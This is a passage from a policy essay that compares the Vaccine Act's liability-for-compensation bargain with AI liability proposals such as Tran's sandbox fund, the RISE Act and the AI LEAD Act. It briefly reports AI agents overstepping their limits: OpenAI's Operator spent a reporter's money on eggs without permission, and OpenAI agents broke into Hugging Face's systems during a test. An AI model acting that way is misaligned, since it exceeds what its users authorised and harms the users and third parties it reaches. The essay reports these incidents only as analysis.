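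Amy Finkelstein's 2004 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* examined how vaccine research responded to three federal policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. One was the Vaccine Act's protection from lawsuits, and the other two increased demand for flu and hepatitis B vaccines. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines for the diseases concerned. So companies invest more when they expect to earn more, which undercuts the idea that a liability shield simply makes them complacent. But her main estimate combines the shield with the two demand policies, and the number of trials does not show whether the new vaccines were safer than the old. Neither study covers the years after *Bruesewitz* or measures how often a manufacturer passes up a safer design because nobody can sue.

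### The autism petitions

Wyeth told the justices that a ruling for the family would bring a "crushing wave" of suits, mainly from the roughly 5,000 families with pending autism petitions. Sotomayor doubted this, because families who had failed to prove causation to the special masters would have had an even harder time in an ordinary court, where they could not rely on the Vaccine Injury Table. She also thought trial judges had enough experience with weak product claims to dismiss them efficiently.

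The ruling barred the design claims, so nobody found out who was right. *Data & Statistics* (2026), published by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the program, records 4,342 dismissed petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, compared with 589 in the two years before. Autism cases probably account for most of the later dismissals.

Later suits over Gardasil, Merck's vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), partly suggest what might have happened if design-defect suits had been allowed. Plaintiffs blamed the vaccine for autoimmune and heart conditions, and they could still bring some claims about warnings. According to Claims Journal's *Merck to Settle Bulk of Gardasil Suits for About $50 Million* (2026), Merck agreed to pay more than $50 million to end more than 200 cases, without admitting liability. Gardasil's sales in 2023 alone were $8.9 billion, so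 the litigation did not come close to driving Merck from the market. But Merck said that settling cost considerably less than defending the cases, which fits Justice Kennedy's worry at oral argument that companies would pay to settle claims they expected to win. The comparison with the autism suits is limited, because thousands of design suits against a cheap childhood vaccine could have been much more damaging.

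### What claimants receive

By August 1, 2026, people had filed 30,096 petitions with the program since 1988. HRSA counts 13,310 as compensable and 13,360 as dismissed. The fund had paid out about $5.67 billion, including $5.02 billion to petitioners and $650 million to lawyers.

About half of all decided petitions have succeeded, but the success rate has risen from about a third through fiscal year 2010 to about three quarters since fiscal year 2013. The program added flu vaccines in 2005, and they now account for 62 percent of all successful petitions. Most of these claimants are adults, many with shoulder injuries from the injection, rather than children with lifelong disabilities. The average award has fallen accordingly, from roughly $836,000 in the decade before *Bruesewitz* to about $138,000 in fiscal year 2025. Lawyers received 31 percent of what the fund paid out that year.

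About 60 percent of these awards come from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards is not a count of people injured by vaccines. The program has compensated about two people for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024.

Petitions take two to three years on average, far longer than the 240 days the statute sets and only about a year less than vaccine lawsuits took in the early 1980s. The Act allows no more than eight special masters, although petitions have risen from 104 in fiscal year 1997 to 1,300 in fiscal year 2025. Congress capped awards for pain and suffering at $250,000 in 1986 and has not raised the cap, although prices have roughly tripled. People must file within three years of the first symptom, and those who file late can lose both the award and the right to sue. A federal appeals court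 ruled against a group of Gardasil plaintiffs for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck Defeats Appeal Attempting to Revive Gardasil Safety Suits* (2025).

The Justice Department reported in 2010 that 99.8 percent of successful claimants had accepted their awards and given up any suit. This suggests that they preferred their awards to the chance of winning in court. They may still have accepted inadequate awards, because most courts already treated design claims as barred, which made suing a poor alternative. The figure also excludes everyone who, like Hannah Bruesewitz, received nothing.

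### COVID-19 vaccines and the PREP Act

People who blame a COVID-19 vaccine for an injury have a much worse deal. Except for willful misconduct, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) bars almost every claim against those who make, distribute or administer the vaccine, including design, manufacturing and warning claims. Reed Smith's *Tenth Circuit holds that PREP Act preempts vaccine breach of contract claim* describes an appeals court ruling that applied the immunity even to a breach-of-contract suit over a vaccine injury.

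A separate federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, pays for serious injuries. Claimants have one year from the date of the dose to file. Officials decide the claims without a hearing, and no court can review the outcome. The fund covers medical expenses and lost income that other sources have not paid, but not pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. According to the Government Accountability Office, the program had received more than 13,000 claims by June 2024, most of them over COVID-19 products. It had decided about a quarter of them and found about 3 percent of the decided claims eligible.

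The makers of these vaccines therefore have more protection than Wyeth had, and injured people have a weaker claim. Congress had a reason to grant broader immunity in an emergency, when it wanted companies to produce new vaccines quickly and in huge quantities, but that reason does less to explain the poor compensation.

### The bargain in late 2026

The Vaccine Act still allows warning claims, but they have become hard to win. In March 2024 a federal judge in North Carolina, who was handling more than 140 Gardasil cases together, ruled on two test cases. According to the Network for Public Health Law's summary, *In Re*, he dismissed the claims about design, manufacturing, negligence and warnings to patients, and allowed only claims that Merck had failed to warn medical providers. A year later he rejected those too. According to the law firm Dechert, he found that Merck had no legal authority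 to change the label on its own, so it could not have obeyed both federal law and the state-law duty the plaintiffs asserted.

This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the government's position in *Bruesewitz*. The Justice Department had defended treating design and warning claims differently partly by arguing that a company can always correct a bad label, and relatively quickly. If other courts follow the Gardasil ruling, injured people may lose much of the ability to sue that the Act left them. But the judge also found the evidence that the vaccine had caused the illnesses far too weak, so a narrower view of preemption would not have solved all of the plaintiffs' problems. They appealed, but the 2026 settlement includes the North Carolina cases and will probably prevent an appellate ruling. It also resolved a Los Angeles case that could have been the first Gardasil suit to reach a jury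 verdict.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long questioned vaccine safety, helped prepare that Los Angeles case as a lawyer. He is now Secretary of Health and Human Services and heads the department that defends against petitions in the compensation program and maintains the Vaccine Injury Table. Claims Journal reports that he has waived his right to referral fees from Gardasil suits. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes his October 2026 announcement of a clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Better data on rare injuries would help fill the vacuum that Sotomayor described. But paying doctors for reports may increase their number even if vaccines are not causing more harm, and a report alone cannot establish that a vaccine caused an injury.

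Kennedy has also tried to shorten the list of vaccines recommended for children. A judge temporarily blocked the change in March 2026, and the government appealed. The list matters to the bargain because a new vaccine cannot be added to the Table until the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or, under a 2016 amendment, in pregnant women. A vaccine already on the Table is not removed automatically when it loses its recommendation, because changing the Table requires a formal rulemaking. If the Secretary removed a vaccine, its maker would lose its liability protection and people injured by later doses would lose access to the compensation fund.

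In 2023 Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker proposed keeping the manufacturers' protection from suits but raising the caps, extending the filing deadline, appointing more special masters and bringing COVID-19 vaccines into the program. HRSA's list of covered vaccines still did not include COVID-19 vaccines in August 2026. Representative Paul Gosar introduced the End the Vaccine Carveout Act in July 2025, which would remove the manufacturers' protection.

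## AI liability proposals compared with the vaccine bargain

*Bruesewitz* settled the meaning of one clause in the Vaccine Act, so it does not govern lawsuits over AI. Writers on AI liability are more interested in the exchange behind the case, protection from lawsuits in return for a compensation fund. Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics and Iskandar Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, both invoke the vaccine program. Two Senate bills, the RISE Act and the AI LEAD Act, do not mention vaccines, but they are worth comparing with the program because each would change who can sue over a design and what an injured person gets.

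### A public fund for supervised trials

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some of its rules so that companies can test new products on real customers. The companies usually remain liable for any harm they cause. *Who Foots the Bill?*, a 2025 conference paper by Tran, argues that people injured in these trials would still struggle to get compensation. It proposes a state-backed fund, modeled on vaccine compensation, that would pay them without proof of fault.

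Tran's best argument is that relaxing safety rules makes negligence harder to prove. Plaintiffs often prove it by showing that a company broke a safety rule, so a government that suspends the rule weakens their case and has good reason to share the cost. Tran adds that outsiders can rarely trace why a complex AI system did what it did, that several companies may have contributed to it, and that small developers may be unable to pay.

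Tran wants public money to pay for the fund, whereas a tax on vaccines pays for the vaccine program. Without a similar tax on AI products, their prices would not reflect even the average harm they cause.

Tran also proposes no counterpart to the Vaccine Injury Table. A no-fault fund still needs a way to decide whether the product caused the injury, and Hannah Bruesewitz's petition failed on that point. Tran's examples of AI harm include discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy. Such a table seems hard to write for disinformation, and it is unclear who would file the claim.

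Tran's main paper proposes running the fund alongside strict liability, but *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran 2025), a shorter companion paper, leaves open whether the fund should supplement or replace lawsuits and how governments and companies should divide the cost. If people can still sue, developers keep their reason to take care, and the fund mainly helps those who cannot identify the responsible company or collect from it. If the fund replaces lawsuits, only the trial's supervisors can press for a safer design. Tran replies that compensation and deterrence are separate goals, and that claims data would show regulators which systems are dangerous. That is true, but the data would prevent harm only if regulators acted on them.

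Tran compares small AI developers to the DTP manufacturers of the 1980s, but concedes that liability rules "have not yet demonstrably impeded innovation." Congress acted in 1986 in response to a shortage that had already happened. A forecast that liability will impede AI innovation may be enough reason for a small trial program, but it is a weak basis for taking away anyone's right to sue.

### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

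Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on June 12, 2025. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The bill defines an error to include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, so the immunity covers ordinary carelessness. It does not cover recklessness, willful misconduct, fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

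In return, the developer must publish a model card and the model specification before release. The model card describes the training data, test results and known limits, and the specification contains the instructions that set the product's intended behavior. The developer may black out trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gives written reasons. It must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail, and must update everything within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity only for harm that the delay causes.

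The RISE Act would be stricter than the vaccine bargain in one respect. It would require an AI developer to publish a serious failure once it found one, while a vaccine maker need not tell the FDA about a safer design it knows of. But the developer would not have to fix the failure, and a developer that did not look for failures would have little to publish.

No agency would license the product or review the documents. A court would examine them only after an injury, when the developer claimed immunity. The bill requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which assumes that the peers have settled on good practices. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, doubts that they have and warns that professionals could rely on incomplete or outdated information.

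The larger difference from the Vaccine Act is the lack of a compensation fund. Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that misses a tumor. The developer's documents disclosed that the tool sometimes missed tumors of this kind, but the developer had a better, unreleased version that would have caught this one. The patient has no malpractice claim if a careful radiologist would also have relied on the tool, and no claim against the developer unless it was reckless. Unlike Hannah's parents, the patient would also have no compensation program to petition.

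Senator Cynthia Lummis denied that her AI bill creates blanket immunity and stressed that professionals remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, press release, 2025). The Vaccine Act similarly lets a manufacturer warn the doctor instead of the patient. This division of responsibility makes sense where the professional can check the output, as a lawyer can look up a case that an AI tool cites, but less sense where people use the tool because it detects things they cannot.

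The bill has made little progress. FYI's bill tracker, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, listed no cosponsors in April 2026, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June.

### Design claims under the AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) takes the opposite course. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would let people sue AI developers in federal court over careless design, poor warnings and broken express warranties, and would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue.

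A claimant alleging a design defect would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Justice Sotomayor's test for vaccines is similar, but she would have made the manufacturer prove that no feasible alternative existed, while the bill puts the burden on the injured person, who will usually know far less about the system than its developer. However, a claimant need not show an alternative if the design is "manifestly unreasonable," and a court may infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. The patient with the missed tumor would have a reasonable case, since the developer's own better version would be the alternative.

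Justice Scalia's complaint that such a test is too vague also applies here. A chatbot that refuses more requests may be safer and less useful, and the bill does not specify how much usefulness a developer must give up. But his other main argument, that Congress had left vaccine design to experts, does not apply to general-purpose AI models, because no federal agency licenses them before release. If Congress barred design claims over these models, no one would be responsible for judging their design.

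The bill would reassure developers much less than the Vaccine Act reassured manufacturers. Following federal safety rules would count in a developer's favor but would not decide the case. States could keep stronger protections. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive a customer's rights, and people could sue over harm from before the bill became law. The bill would create no compensation fund, so payment would depend on finding a solvent defendant. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the claimant could recover from the business that deployed the system.

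### Shields, funds and mixtures

Haykel's August 2025 report considers lawsuits, immunity and no-fault funds as ways of dealing with harm from AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf with little supervision. One of its examples is OpenAI's Operator, which spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission. The reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account, so a court might find him partly at fault. In Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even one percent at fault recovers nothing. In 33 other states, the same is true of a plaintiff who bears about half the fault or more. Hardly anyone would sue over $31.43 anyway, which is a point in favor of a fund for small, common losses.

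The case for shields deserves more credit than it usually gets. Haykel notes that protected companies have, in principle, more reason to open their safety practices to outsiders. The DTP litigation also shows that courts can hold a company liable for injuries its product probably did not cause. Liability may also discourage products whose benefits go mostly to their users. An AI tool that finds more cancers than doctors do will still miss some, and if its developer pays for every miss but earns only a small fee for each tumor found, the developer may withdraw a tool that saves lives. This argument is stronger for narrow tools with known error rates than for general-purpose agents, whose failures nobody can list in advance.

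A liability shield can be limited in different ways. Haykel suggests capping damages, or protecting developers only from customers who chose to use the product, so that bystanders could still sue. The RISE Act covers only professional use, but within that area it bars suits by bystanders as well as clients. If an engineer used an AI tool to design a footbridge and the bridge fell because of the tool's error, an injured pedestrian could not sue the developer, even if it had been careless, as long as it had made the required disclosures.

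The report also examines California's proposed SB 813, which would let private bodies certify AI developers and give certified developers a defense in court. These bodies would depend on developers as paying clients, and Haykel fears the bodies would compete for them by being lenient. The FDA has its own weaknesses, but a vaccine company cannot take its application to a more lenient regulator.

Haykel is equally cautious about funds. Administrators would need data on how often agents cause harm and how much it costs to set sensible contributions, and those data barely exist. If joining were voluntary, the safest developers might stay out to avoid subsidizing the others. The vaccine program avoids this problem because its tax is compulsory. Developers would also tend to take less care if a fund covered the losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Basing contributions on each developer's record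 of harm would reduce it, but would require the same missing data. Haykel recommends a federal system for reporting incidents and a pilot fund for a narrow class of harm, such as unauthorized payments by financial agents.

Some existing schemes combine a fund with the right to sue. No-fault car insurance pays for ordinary injuries but lets people sue over severe ones. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, and tries to recover the money from the polluter afterward. This looks like a better model for AI than the vaccine program, because the injured person gets paid early and the responsible company still has a reason to take care. Haykel also mentions making immunity conditional on outside audits and membership in a compensation fund, which would come closest to the bargain of 1986.

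### The 2026 dispute over exemptions

The argument reached national politics on September 15, 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI labs "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for." The labs' requests on the public record are narrower. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" as part of a plan to slow AI development. Such a waiver would presumably protect competitors from antitrust law while they talked, without stopping an injured person from suing. However, OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

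In the opinion piece *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), Zephyr Teachout writes that the AI industry is asking for antitrust immunity, its own regulator and preemption of state laws. Preemption could matter most to injured people, because a federal statute that displaced state rules on AI might also displace tort claims, depending on its wording. Teachout argues that liability deters investors from funding dangerous products, and credits it with safer cars and better drug warnings. The history of vaccines supports this argument only in part, because vaccine companies sometimes improved their designs without facing design claims.

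Bessent repeated his position a week later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he held OpenAI's management responsible for a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes a wider turn toward liability in the administration. Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, the president's AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm.

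But existing law may not support this policy. Legal experts told Eastland that the law may be too weak for the federal government to act on, and few precedents show how careful a developer must be or how developers and users share responsibility. Refusing an exemption does not answer those questions.

Some members of Congress want to address AI liability by statute. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described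 a House Democrat's proposal from the same day, evidently the CLAIM Act, as draft legislation.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Feature | Vaccine Act | Tran's sandbox fund | RISE Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing before sale | FDA license | Supervised trial with some rules relaxed | None; the developer publishes documents | None |
| Defined list of injuries | Yes, with onset times | None proposed | None | None |
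| Funded remedy | Yes, from a tax on each dose | Yes, from public money; companies' share undecided | None | None; the defendant pays |
| Claims that survive | Manufacturing and warning claims, with limits | Undecided; the main paper keeps strict liability | Recklessness, willful misconduct and fraud; malpractice claims against the professional | Design, warning and warranty claims; stronger state law |
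| Threat to supply | Two of three domestic DTP makers had left | Predicted for small developers | Sponsor cites legal uncertainty, not a shortage | None cited |

The comparison is strongest on the difficulties of suing. People injured by AI, like the families who sued over DTP, may face slow cases, expensive experts and doubt about causation. The comparison also fits some products fairly well. A diagnostic tool closely resembles a vaccine if regulators have tested it, many patients benefit from it and it fails in known ways. A fund to compensate people harmed by those failures seems practical.

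The vaccine comparison fits the AI industry as a whole badly. In 1986 Congress feared that manufacturers would stop making vaccines children needed. A shortage of AI was not the concern in September 2026, when, Bracken reports, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk backed Amodei's plan to slow down.

Vaccines also protect people who never receive them, which helps justify public support for vaccine makers. In a later paper, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) accepts that AI is not clearly a public good in the same way. Private companies earn most of the profit, so a government fund could leave taxpayers with the losses and encourage carelessness. Tran therefore finds the case for public money strongest where the government is closely involved, as in sandboxes or its own use of AI. This retreat is sensible, and it leaves little support for a general AI fund on the vaccine model.

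The vaccine bargain also fits bystanders poorly. Nearly everyone the vaccine program compensates received the vaccine, after a doctor had a chance to explain the risks. Hugging Face, however, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A bystander's loss of the right to sue is harder to justify than a customer's, because the bystander has accepted no terms and may get no benefit from the system. Trahan and Haykel both account for this, Trahan by focusing on third parties and Haykel by limiting the shield to claims by customers.

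A vaccine's side effects usually appear one person at a time, so the vaccine fund can pay claims steadily from its tax revenue. A single flaw in a widely used AI model could harm many people on the same day. If 100,000 people each had a claim worth $138,000, roughly the vaccine program's average award in fiscal year 2025, the total would be $13.8 billion, more than twice what the fund has paid out since 1988.

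Lawsuits do not solve this either, because a bankrupt developer cannot pay. Tran instead uses nuclear power as a model. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators bought private insurance for the first $50 million to $65 million of damage, and the federal government agreed to cover losses above that. A layered scheme can cover much larger accidents, though the public guarantee brings back moral hazard.

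Bessent's example was an extinction-level event, after which no court or fund could pay anyone. A developer also has little financial reason to fear damages far beyond what it owns. Preventing losses on that scale depends on checking a system before its release, as the FDA does with vaccines, but none of the three main proposals would require such checks for AI in general.
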